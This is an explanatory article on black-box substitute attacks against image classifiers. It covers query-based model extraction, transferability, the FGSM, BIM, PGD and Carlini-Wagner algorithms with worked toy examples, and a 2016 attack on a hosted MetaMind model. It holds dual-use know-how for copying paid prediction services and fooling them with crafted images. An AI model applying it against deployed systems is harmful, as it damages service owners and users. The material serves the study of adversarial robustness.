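# Substitute model training for black-box adversarial attacks and the role of attack choice

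## What is a substitute attack, and where does the choice of attack enter?

A substitute attack is a way of making an image classifier err when the attacker can send it images and read its output but cannot look inside it. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate this classifier, which is called the target model. They then look for small image changes that make the substitute misclassify, and hope that the target misclassifies the changed images too. Many papers call the substitute a surrogate.

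*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the commercial services through which cloud companies sell predictions. A customer submits an input, pays for the query and gets an output, but never sees the model's architecture or parameters. Any such customer can collect these inputs and outputs to train a copy of the model.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

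A classifier takes an image, which is a list of pixel values, and computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its predicted label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which that label changes, for instance from "3" to "8". The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit a given label, and training lowers it by adjusting the model's parameters, or weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input holds the weights fixed and gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises.

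An adversarial example is an input *x* with a small added change δ that causes a model to misclassify *x* + δ. The size of the change, measured by a norm ‖·‖, must stay within a perturbation budget ε, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts one chosen wrong class.

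Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to adjust. The gradient gives a useful direction for all of them at once, so the best-known attack algorithms use it: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that the gradient comes from backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. Backpropagation works from the output back to the input and needs the weights at each layer. In the white-box setting, the attacker has these weights. Otherwise, the attacker can't run gradient-based algorithms on the model directly, but can use a substitute model to supply the gradient.

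### What a query returns

In the black-box setting, the attacker can query the target but doesn't know its weights or gradients. An attacker with label access learns only the predicted class, while one with probability access learns the probability of every class. The probabilities give much more information. For example, an image that scores 0.51 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog" lies close to a decision boundary, which the label "cat" alone would not show. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) carried out the first substitute attack on a remotely hosted neural network in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They assumed label access because, they argued, real attackers have it more often.

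There is also a middle case, where the service returns scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK*. They think this case is the most likely one with deployed services, but they found only one attack designed for it.

In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained one substitute on a target classifier's probabilities and another on its labels. The target classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then ran non-targeted BIM on each substitute, counting only images that the target had originally classified correctly. Examples from the probability-trained substitute fooled the target 59.71% of the time, and those from the label-trained substitute 28.42%. The extra information did not help against a simple digit classifier that they hosted on Microsoft Azure, where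 the label-trained substitute did slightly better, 98.35% against 96.42%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the probability-trained substitute had overfitted to a weak target.

Attacks called "black-box" also differ widely in what else the attacker has. Some studies give the attacker the target's own training images, some give similar images or a ready-made model, and some give nothing. Success rates from such different starting points are not comparable, a point Suya and colleagues make throughout their survey.

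### The procedure

Most substitute attacks follow the same course:

1. The attacker gathers a set of inputs, which may be real images, synthetic ones or a mixture.
2. They send these to the target and record the label or the probabilities that come back.
3. They train the substitute to reproduce the recorded outputs. The correct class of an image plays no part here, and if the target labels a dog "cat", the substitute should too.
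4. In many methods they use the half-trained substitute to generate further inputs, have the target label those as well, and train again.
5. They run a white-box attack on the finished substitute, whose weights they know.
6. They send the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

The last step depends on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples crafted on one model to fool another. The usual explanation is that two models that do the same task have similar decision boundaries, so a change that moves an image across one boundary often moves it across the other. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how similar the models are near the relevant boundaries and how well the attack finds examples that generalise beyond the model it runs on. The choice of attack can affect both, since it may shape the substitute as well as the final examples.

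*Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that transfer-based attacks, though often successful, are not guaranteed to work on the target. Whether a single example will transfer is especially hard to predict. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an experiment with two substitutes that differed only in their random initial weights. Among the examples that transferred from at least one substitute to at least one target, the two substitutes gave matching transfer results for only 27% in the non-targeted case and 14% in the targeted case. An attacker can therefore estimate the success rate over many images far more reliably than they can predict which images will work.

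Some transfer attacks do not train a substitute on the target's output. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker already has a surrogate and does not query the target while crafting adversarial examples. Such an attack skips steps 1 to 4, so it has no training on the target's labels in which to use an attack algorithm.

The other main family of black-box attacks uses no substitute and instead queries the target for every image. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) cites ZOO, which estimates the target's gradient from finite differences (change the input slightly, see how the output moves), and Square Attack, which aims to use fewer queries. In Zhou and colleagues' Azure experiment, the Boundary attack, which is also in this family, took about 670 queries per image and always succeeded. Their own label-trained substitute took 20 million queries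 to train and none afterwards, so on those figures it needs fewer queries in total only after about 30,000 images. Papernot and colleagues, however, trained their substitute on only thousands of labelled inputs. Some hybrid methods use a substitute to find a good starting point and then refine it by querying the target.

### Two places for an attack algorithm

An algorithm such as PGD can appear in both step 4 and step 5 of the procedure above, for different purposes. The phrase "uses PGD" in a paper may refer to either step.

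The evaluation attack is the algorithm that the attacker runs on the trained substitute to craft adversarial examples for the target. Every substitute attack needs one, and any white-box algorithm will work because the attacker knows all the substitute's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) names the whole procedure after this algorithm, so a substitute black-box attack that ends with FGSM is called "FGSM-SBA", a label that doesn't indicate how the substitute was trained.

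The training attack is the algorithm that generates inputs for training the substitute. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes a training loop that leaves the choice of attack open. The loop trains a substitute on a small seed set, runs some attack algorithm on that substitute to get a perturbation, and uses the perturbed input to extend the training data. An attack is used here because it finds inputs near the substitute's decision boundary, where the substitute is most likely to be wrong about the target. Suppose the attack alters an image of a 3 until the substitute labels it 8. If the target also returns 8, the substitute's boundary was about right at that point. If the target still returns 3, the boundary was misplaced, and training on the target's label moves it.

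This is adversarial substitute training, which is easy to confuse with adversarial training, a defence. The two may use the same inputs but with different labels. A defender labels the input with its true class, 3, so that the model learns to resist the perturbation. The attacker uses whatever label the target returned, even if it is wrong, because they want a substitute that makes the same mistakes as the target.

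Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Data*, use an attack both to train the substitute and to craft the final adversarial examples. A generator network produces synthetic images, an attack perturbs them on the current substitute, and the substitute trains on both sets of images with the target's outputs. They use PGD by default for both purposes, so a high success rate alone is not enough to determine which use of PGD was responsible.

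*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) describes a substitute that starts to do badly on clean images once it trains only on adversarial ones. The paper's remedy is to train on clean data first, then on a mix of clean and adversarial images.

Some methods have no training attack. Zhou and colleagues' generator is trained to produce images on which the substitute and target differ, without perturbing any existing image, and FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are used only after the substitute is complete. An attacker with plenty of natural images can also have the target label those. In both cases, the only attack to choose is the one used for evaluation.

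### Three measures of a substitute

Papers judge substitutes by three measures that are easy to confuse. Write *f*(*x*) for the target's label, *g*(*x*) for the substitute's and *y* for the true class. Test accuracy is the share of test images with *g*(*x*) = *y*. Agreement, which some papers call fidelity, is the share with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) points out that agreement counts matching errors as well as matching correct predictions. Attack success rate is the share of crafted examples that fool the target, which for a non-targeted attack means *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, where δ is the perturbation added to the image.

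A substitute's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the target when the target makes mistakes. If the target is right on 90% of test images, a perfect copy also has 90% accuracy, while a substitute that is right on every image agrees with the target on only 90%. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, therefore treat accuracy and agreement as conflicting goals, and argue that an attacker who wants adversarial examples should care about agreement.

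Even high agreement can mislead, because researchers usually measure it on ordinary test images rather than adversarial examples. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They gave the attacker the target's exact training set and varied only the sources of randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. The models agreed on about 93% of the test set, but on only 65% to 74% of adversarial examples that FGSM had crafted on the target. Only agreement on every possible input makes the two models interchangeable, and training a substitute on a limited set of labelled inputs doesn't guarantee that. For small networks with a single hidden layer, the same team recovered the weights almost exactly, and every adversarial example they crafted on the copies transferred.

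A non-targeted attack can succeed even when the substitute and target models disagree. If the substitute labels a perturbed image of a cat "dog" and the target labels it "frog", the attack has still worked because the target's label is wrong.

A substitute can produce successful adversarial examples even when its own accuracy is low. In Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the substitute that reached 59.71% success with BIM classified only 25.15% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Examples from a model trained on the target's own training set did no better, at 59.18%. This is probably because the attack uses the substitute's gradients and depends little on its labels. Papernot and colleagues observed that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with the target's. Unlike the other two measures, the success rate also depends on the evaluation attack. With the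 same substitute, FGSM reached 39.63%, PGD 29.10% and Carlini-Wagner 13.52%, but the average perturbation size differed between attacks, so these figures don't rank them fairly.

Within a single training method, a more accurate substitute may well be the better one, but accuracy is a poor guide for comparing substitutes trained by different methods. Papernot and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong correlation" between a substitute's accuracy and the transfer of its examples, after a traffic-sign substitute with 60.12% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71.42%. But in their results on handwritten digits, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76% across nine substitute architectures, and the correlation between the two works out to about 0.88 (0.81 without the one architecture that was identical to the target's).

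Success rates can also mislead, because papers differ in which examples they count. Zhou and colleagues leave out images that the target already got wrong. Papernot and colleagues include them, so a few percent of their examples would count as successes with no perturbation. They also use "success rate" for the share of examples that fools the substitute and "transferability" for the share that fools the target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a fooling rate that counts only examples that fool the source model. If 80 of 100 crafted examples fool the substitute and 40 of those also fool the target, the attack success rate is 40% of all crafted examples, or 50% of those that fool the substitute.

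## How do FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner construct an adversarial example?

In a substitute attack, all four algorithms run entirely on the substitute and cost no queries to the target. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix how far the image may move and push the loss as high as they can within that limit:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbols *x*, δ and ε mean the same as before, *L* is the substitute's loss, and *y* is the class that the attacker wants the model to abandon, normally the true one. Carlini-Wagner, in its most common version, fixes how clearly the model must misclassify and looks for the smallest change that achieves it:

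minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to the model scoring some other class above *y* by at least κ

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes maximum-confidence attacks from minimum-distance attacks. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) divides earlier attacks in the same way.

Two very small models are enough to show what this difference does. Let an "image" have two pixels, *a* and *b*, with values from 0 to 2. The substitute and the target each compute one score:

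- substitute: *s* = 3*a* + *b* − 2
- target: *t* = 2*a* + 2*b* − 2.1

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For the input (1, 1), the scores are *s* = 2 and *t* = 1.9, so both models predict A. The attacker knows the formula for *s* but not for *t*, and wants the target to predict B.

### FGSM: one step of full size

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

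*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

The term ∇*L*(*x*, *y*) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of this gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

The FGSM perturbation exactly maximizes a linear approximation of the loss. Close to *x*, the loss changes by roughly the sum of *d*ᵢδᵢ over all pixels, where *d*ᵢ is the gradient for pixel *i* and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. Each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when each δᵢ is either ε or −ε, whichever has the same sign as *d*ᵢ. A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore changes as much as one with a large gradient, since changing it does not increase the L∞ norm.

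In the two-pixel example, darkening either pixel lowers *s*, which raises the loss for class A. With ε = 0.6, FGSM lowers both pixels by 0.6, to (0.4, 0.4). The substitute's score drops by 0.6 × (3 + 1) = 2.4, to −0.4. The target's score also drops by 0.6 × (2 + 2) = 2.4, to −0.5. Both models now predict B, so the attack has transferred.

The same arithmetic explains why very small changes can matter in a large image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has *n* weights of average size *m*, FGSM shifts its output by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 and pixel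 values from 0 to 1.

FGSM needs only one gradient computation and does not check whether the predicted class has changed. It uses the whole perturbation budget even when a much smaller change would have pushed the image across the decision boundary. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce the loss for that class.

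### BIM: many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and computes a new gradient each time:

*x*₀ = *x*, *x*ₙ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₙ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₙ, *y*)))

The subscript counts steps and α is the step size. After each step, Clip limits each pixel to values that are within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 250 on a scale of 0 to 255 can end anywhere from 234 to 255.

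Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 20 steps for ε = 16. That is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range if it keeps moving in one direction. In the two-pixel example with α = 0.2, BIM moves through (0.8, 0.8), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), and any further step is clipped back to (0.4, 0.4). BIM reaches the same point as FGSM here, but computes three gradients instead of one.

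On a real network, the extra gradients make BIM more effective than FGSM, at least against the model used to compute them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) assigned each image a random wrong class as its target and searched for the smallest ε at which each method succeeded. FGSM succeeded on 42% of MNIST digits and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, while BIM succeeded on every image in both sets. BIM's average ε on CIFAR-10 was also about half as large, 0.014 against 0.029, although the FGSM average covers only the images on which it succeeded.

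Kurakin and colleagues found a limit to BIM's advantage in non-targeted attacks on Inception v3, a classifier for large photographs. BIM reduced the classifier's accuracy more than FGSM did while ε was below 48, but larger values did not improve it further. Accuracy on FGSM images kept falling as ε grew, because FGSM changes of that size make the picture unrecognizable, even to people.

### PGD: a random start

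Projected gradient descent takes the same steps as BIM but begins from a random point within the budget:

*x*₀ = *x* + *u*, *x*ₙ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₙ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₙ, *y*)))

Each entry of *u* is a random number drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. The projection Π returns the nearest point that the budget allows. For the L∞ norm this is the clipping that BIM already does. For an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

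A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading. On some defended networks, the loss surface slopes one way very close to the image and another way slightly further out. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that a random step followed by a single FGSM step worked better than two BIM steps on one such network. The random first step helped more than a first step along the gradient, which indicates that the gradient at the original image was misleading.

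The attacker can also run PGD several times from different starts and keep the image with the highest loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses, so one run usually raises the loss almost as much as many. The different endpoints may still be useful for a training attack, since repeated PGD runs on one image can supply several different queries, while BIM returns the same image every time.

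Restarts mattered somewhat more against a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack. The network correctly classified 95.6% of MNIST digits under FGSM with ε = 0.3, 93.2% under a single 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change with a chosen margin

The requirement that a model must misclassify is hard to optimise directly, because the predicted label jumps at the boundary and gives no gradient on either side. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty. Their attack works with the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities at its last step, and its L2 version solves:

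minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *m*(*x* + δ)

*m*(*x′*) = max(*u*(*x′*) − *v*(*x′*), −κ)

Here *u* is the logit of class *y*, *v* is the highest logit among the other classes, and *c* is a positive constant that sets the weight of the penalty. The difference *u* − *v* is positive when the model predicts *y*, zero on the decision boundary, and negative when the model predicts another class. Carlini and Wagner wrote the penalty for targeted attacks, where the chosen class must have the highest logit. The non-targeted form here is equivalent to the one in the manual of a software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), except that the manual adds the constant κ.

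The confidence parameter κ sets where the penalty stops falling. Once the winning class leads by κ, *m* stays at −κ even if the image moves further, so only the distance term is left to reduce. Xu and colleagues give this as the advantage over the usual training loss, which never goes completely flat and so keeps pushing the image to change. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible penalties, the best produced changes about three times smaller than the worst.

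In the two-pixel example, *u* − *v* is *s*. The shortest route to a lower *s* follows the weights (3, 1), so the attack changes *a* three times as much as *b*. With κ = 0, it stops on the substitute's boundary at (0.4, 0.8), where *s* = 0. The target's score there is 0.3, so the target still predicts A and the attack fails. With κ = 1, it continues along the same line to (0.1, 0.7), where *s* = −1, *t* = −0.5, and both models predict B.

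The example also shows what *c* does. While the penalty is falling, the best change is −*c*/2 times the weights. With *c* = 0.2, the attack stops at (0.7, 0.9), where *s* is still 1, because moving further would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the penalty term. With κ = 0, the attack needs *c* = 0.4 to reach the boundary, and any larger value gives the same point. In a real network, a large *c* is harmful because the early steps then reduce the penalty without keeping the distance small. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest *c* that works.

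Carlini and Wagner also keep pixels in the valid range of 0 to 1 without clipping. They write each pixel of the new image as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and optimise *w*, which can take any value. When comparing penalties, they tried 20 values of *c* per image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, although most runs were close to their final answer after 1,000.

Stored images have whole-number pixel values, so the attacker must round the adversarial example's pixel values before sending it. Rounding can undo a change that only just crosses the decision boundary. If this happens, Carlini and Wagner adjust individual pixels.

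| Attack | What the attacker fixes | What the algorithm optimises | Starting point | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | largest pixel change, ε | a linear estimate of the loss | the original image | 1 |
| BIM | ε, step size α, number of steps | the loss | the original image | one per step |
| PGD | ε, α, number of steps | the loss | a random point within the budget | one per step, for each restart |
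| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | margin κ | the L2 distance, once the margin is met | usually the original image | thousands, for each value of *c* |

Published tables do not always use these names as defined here. Some papers use "PGD" for an attack without a random start, which is BIM. Mądry and colleagues use "CW" for an attack that optimises Carlini and Wagner's penalty with PGD inside a fixed budget, instead of looking for the smallest change. A "CW" result can therefore come from either kind of attack.

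### When FGSM, BIM and PGD give the same answer

PGD also ends at (0.4, 0.4) in the two-pixel example. Suppose its random start is (1.3, 0.7) and its step size is 0.2. Pixel *b* reaches 0.4 after two steps and stays there, while pixel *a* takes five. From the farthest possible start, (1.6, 1.6), both pixels take six steps.

This happens because the substitute is linear and has two classes, so the signs of its gradient are the same everywhere and every step of every method points to the same corner of the allowed square. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact in this case, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that more elaborate methods for maximising the loss cannot improve on it. With more than two classes, the gradient of a linear model's loss is a mixture of the weights of several classes. The mixture shifts as the class probabilities change, so the gradient's signs can change too.

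On a linear model, BIM and PGD also need enough steps to match FGSM. BIM needs ε/α steps, but PGD may need twice as many, because a pixel can start at the wrong end of its range. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, so a pixel can move at most 0.4 within a range 0.6 wide. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, a third of the pixels would start too far away to reach the corner, and PGD would end with a slightly lower loss than FGSM.

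The methods behave differently when the gradient changes sign along the way. Take a substitute with a single pixel and the score |*a* − 0.65| − 0.15, where a positive score again means A. At *a* = 1 the score is 0.2. FGSM with ε = 0.6 jumps to *a* = 0.4, skipping the region where the model predicts B. The score there is 0.1, so the prediction is still A. BIM with steps of 0.1 moves down to 0.7 and then 0.6, where the gradient has reversed, and then alternates between these two values. The score at both is −0.1, so the model predicts B and the attack succeeds.

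Many real networks are piecewise linear, so the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM example lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more region borders than a path in a random direction. The gradient therefore changes along the FGSM step, though crossing a border need not reverse the sign of any of its components.

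A more direct measure is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. *SORA* (2026) gives the formula as:

cos(∇*L*(*x*, *y*), ∇*L*(*x* + η, *y*))

where η is uniform noise within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way in both places. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used this measure to study networks that defenders train on FGSM examples. Such training can suddenly collapse, leaving a network on which FGSM no longer finds the harmful changes. In one collapsed network the alignment was 0.08, and setting one filter to zero raised it to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

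Mądry and colleagues observed that when the budget ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to give a result similar to PGD's. An attacker with a smooth substitute and a small budget therefore gains little by replacing FGSM with PGD. The gain should be larger with a strongly curved substitute, but BIM and PGD then follow curvature that the target may not share.

### A good query and a good final example

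The results for the two-pixel example are:

| Attack on the substitute | Resulting point | L2 distance | Substitute's score | Target's score | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.6 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.849 | −0.4 | −0.5 | B |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.632 | 0 | 0.3 | A |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1 | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.949 | −1 | −0.5 | B |

Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 makes the smallest change, as designed, and is the only attack that fails to transfer. It stops as soon as it reaches the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary lies a little further in that direction. The attack starts to transfer once κ exceeds 0.375. Demontis and colleagues give the same explanation for the general advantage of maximum-confidence attacks, which go deeper into the wrong class but make a larger change. Carlini and Wagner found that transfer between two MNIST networks rose steadily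 as they increased κ from 0 to 20.

Transfer also depends on the direction of the change. Demontis and colleagues derive that an attack transfers better when the target's gradient is large and the angle between it and the substitute's gradient is small. In the example, the target's gradient (2, 2) has length 2.83, and the cosine of its angle with the substitute's gradient (3, 1) is 0.89. Multiplying the two shows that Carlini-Wagner lowers the target's score by 2.53 per unit of distance. FGSM happens to move exactly along the target's gradient, so it lowers the score by the full 2.83.

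That was luck, because pixel *b* would not have mattered if the target's score had been 4*a* − 2.1. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 would then also have transferred, reaching the same target score as FGSM with a smaller change. The example shows how a minimum-distance attack can fail, but one example is not enough to rank the attacks.

Choosing κ is also difficult because it has no fixed scale. If the attacker multiplies the substitute's score by 10, the substitute's predictions stay the same, but the attack with κ = 1 now stops at (0.37, 0.79), where the target's score is 0.22 and the target still labels the point A. Real networks differ in scale by even more. Carlini and Wagner measured logits about 80 times larger in a network trained with one defence than in an ordinary network. A value of κ that works with one substitute may therefore be far too small for another.

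The failed example at (0.4, 0.8) can still be useful during training, because the answer A shows that the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place. At (0.4, 0.4), the answer B only confirms what the substitute already predicted.

Suppose the attacker adds (0.4, 0.8) with label A to the substitute's training data and takes a single step of gradient descent on the standard two-class loss, with a learning rate of 1. The substitute's weights change from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1.4), so their ratio falls from 3 to about 2.3, closer to the target's ratio of 1. From the same starting weights, a step on (0.4, 0.4) with label B gives (2.84, 0.84) and a ratio of about 3.4, which is further from the target's. One step on one point proves little about a full training run, but it shows that training on a successful adversarial example can move the substitute away from the target.

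Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to active learning, in which a model chooses which inputs to have labeled. The comparison fits a substitute attack better, because the target model actually labels each new input.

The most informative query also depends on what the target returns. If it returns only labels, only (0.4, 0.8) reveals an error, but if it returns probabilities, all three points do. If both models convert their scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, their probabilities for class A differ by about 7 percentage points at (0.4, 0.8), 2 at (0.4, 0.4) and 11 at (0.1, 0.7). The largest difference is at the point Carlini-Wagner found with κ = 1, which is also a successful final example.

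## How did the first substitute attack choose its training inputs?

In earlier work, attackers needed their own large labelled dataset to train a substitute. *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early version of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, replaced this dataset with about a hundred images and a rule for making more, called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The rule is a training attack that moves each image one gradient step, computed on the partly trained substitute. The target then labels the new image.

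### The algorithm line by line

The attacker starts with a seed set *S*₀, a step size λ, a number of rounds and an architecture for the substitute. To choose these they need only a rough idea of the task, for instance that the target reads handwritten digits. Algorithm 1 in the paper then repeats three operations:

1. Labelling: query the target for its label *f*(*x*) on every image *x* in the current set.
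2. Training: train the substitute from scratch on these images and labels.
3. Augmentation: add one new image *x′* for each image *x* already in the set.

The new image is

*x′* = *x* + λ · sign(∇*G*ₖ(*x*)), with *k* = *f*(*x*)

Here *G*ₖ(*x*) is the probability the substitute assigns to class *k*, and *k* is the label the target assigned to *x*. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with a row for each class and a column for each pixel, but the step uses only row *k*. After the last round, the algorithm returns the substitute's weights.

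The old images stay in the set, so each augmentation doubles it, and *n* seeds become *n* · 2^ρ images after ρ augmentations. An attacker who stores the answers needs to query each image only once. The table shows this growth for two seed sets that Papernot and colleagues used against MetaMind, a company that hosted neural networks. It also gives the substitute's accuracy on MNIST test digits after each training run.

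| Augmentations | Images from 100 hand-drawn seeds | Accuracy | Images from 150 MNIST seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 18.70% | 150 | 24.86% |
| 1 | 200 | 19.89% | 300 | 41.37% |
| 2 | 400 | 29.79% | 600 | 65.38% |
| 3 | 800 | 36.87% | 1,200 | 74.86% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 40.64% | 2,400 | 80.36% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 56.95% | 4,800 | 79.18% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 67.00% | 9,600 | 81.20% |

Each round keeps every image in the set and adds a shifted copy of it. After six rounds, the 64 images from one seed have therefore taken between zero and six steps, most often three. With λ = 0.1, no pixel is more than 0.6 from its value in the seed. If the gradient's signs never changed, only seven of the 64 images would be distinct.

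Retraining changes the signs, but perhaps not enough to keep new points from overlapping. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) saw this start to happen in a two-dimensional example where the substitute changed too little between rounds. When they ran the attack on MNIST, the substitute's agreement with the target on random images stopped rising at 6,400 queries, and they suspected the same cause.

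### Why not query random images?

A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take 256^784 values, so the attacker can query only a tiny share of them. Papernot and colleagues first tried Gaussian noise as inputs, but the substitutes failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise does not resemble the images the target was built for. The target labels every noisy image, but those labels give little information about where its boundaries between digits lie.

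A test by Juuti and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran an older method that starts from uniformly random images and searches for points close to the substitute's decision boundary. After 102,400 queries, its substitute matched the target on random images better than any other they compared, but its agreement score on real test digits was 6.3%. Points near the boundary apparently help little if that part of the boundary is far from any real image. Jacobian-based augmentation avoids this problem by starting from real images and taking small steps.

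Noise works better on some datasets than on others. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) trained substitutes on uniform noise, with access to the target's output probabilities. The substitute's accuracy was 10.00% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, but 77.68% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Jacobian-based augmentation from 100 seeds reached only 17.16% on SVHN.

Papernot and colleagues stress that they designed the augmentation to approximate the target's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise test accuracy. The MetaMind results fit this aim. The substitute trained from hand-drawn seeds was 14 percentage points less accurate than the one trained from MNIST seeds, but its adversarial examples succeeded only 5.5 points less often.

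### Towards the boundary or away from it?

The augmentation step looks almost identical to FGSM, which adds ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*)). But FGSM differentiates the loss, while the augmentation differentiates the probability of a class. For the usual classification loss, *L* = −log *G*ₖ, the gradients are related by

∇*L* = −∇*G*ₖ / *G*ₖ

Since *G*ₖ is positive, the two gradients have opposite signs at every pixel, so FGSM lowers the probability of the current label, while the augmentation as printed raises it. The printed formula is in effect a targeted FGSM step towards the label that the target model has already assigned.

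The two-pixel models from the previous section show the difference. At (1, 1), both models predict A, with scores of 2 for the substitute and 1.9 for the target. With λ = 0.1, the printed step goes to (1.1, 1.1), where the scores are 2.4 and 2.3, further from both boundaries. A step along the loss gradient goes to (0.9, 0.9), where they are 1.6 and 1.5. Five such steps reach (0.5, 0.5), which is on the substitute's boundary and where the target predicts B. The printed steps never reach a boundary from (1, 1). They would reach one only if the two models disagreed on the starting image, because raising the probability of the target's label would then move the image towards the substitute's boundary.

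The reasoning Papernot and colleagues give for the method does not establish which sign is right. They argue that the attacker needs more labelled points in directions where the model's output varies, but the output varies both forwards and backwards along such a direction. They also write that the enlarged set better represents the target's decision boundaries, which fits a step towards the boundary better than a step away from it.

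Other descriptions of the method disagree:

- CleverHans' *mnist_blackbox.py*, a tutorial script for this attack from a software library, differentiates the class probabilities and sets λ to +0.1, in line with the printed formula.
- Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeat the printed formula for neural networks. For support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, they subtract the weights of the assigned class, and explain that this finds points near the boundary.
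- Juuti and colleagues differentiate the loss, and call the step identical to FGSM on the substitute. Kariyappa and colleagues also use the loss.

The later replications therefore appear to test a step in the opposite direction from the one printed in 2016, which makes their results harder to compare with the originals.

### Results against hosted models

MetaMind's service took 36 hours to train a network on 50,000 MNIST digits and reported an accuracy of 94.97%. Papernot and colleagues could not see the architecture or the training method, and the service returned only labels. They took one seed set from the MNIST test images and made the other by drawing ten of each digit on a laptop trackpad. They used the second set to check that the attack did not depend on seeds resembling the target's training data.

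Both substitutes were trained with λ = 0.1 and six augmentations, then used to craft FGSM examples from all 10,000 MNIST test images. With ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of all examples crafted on the first substitute and 78.72% of all those crafted on the second. At ε = 0.25, MetaMind labelled 89% of the perturbed 3s as 8s, and as ε grew it labelled most images as 4 or 8.

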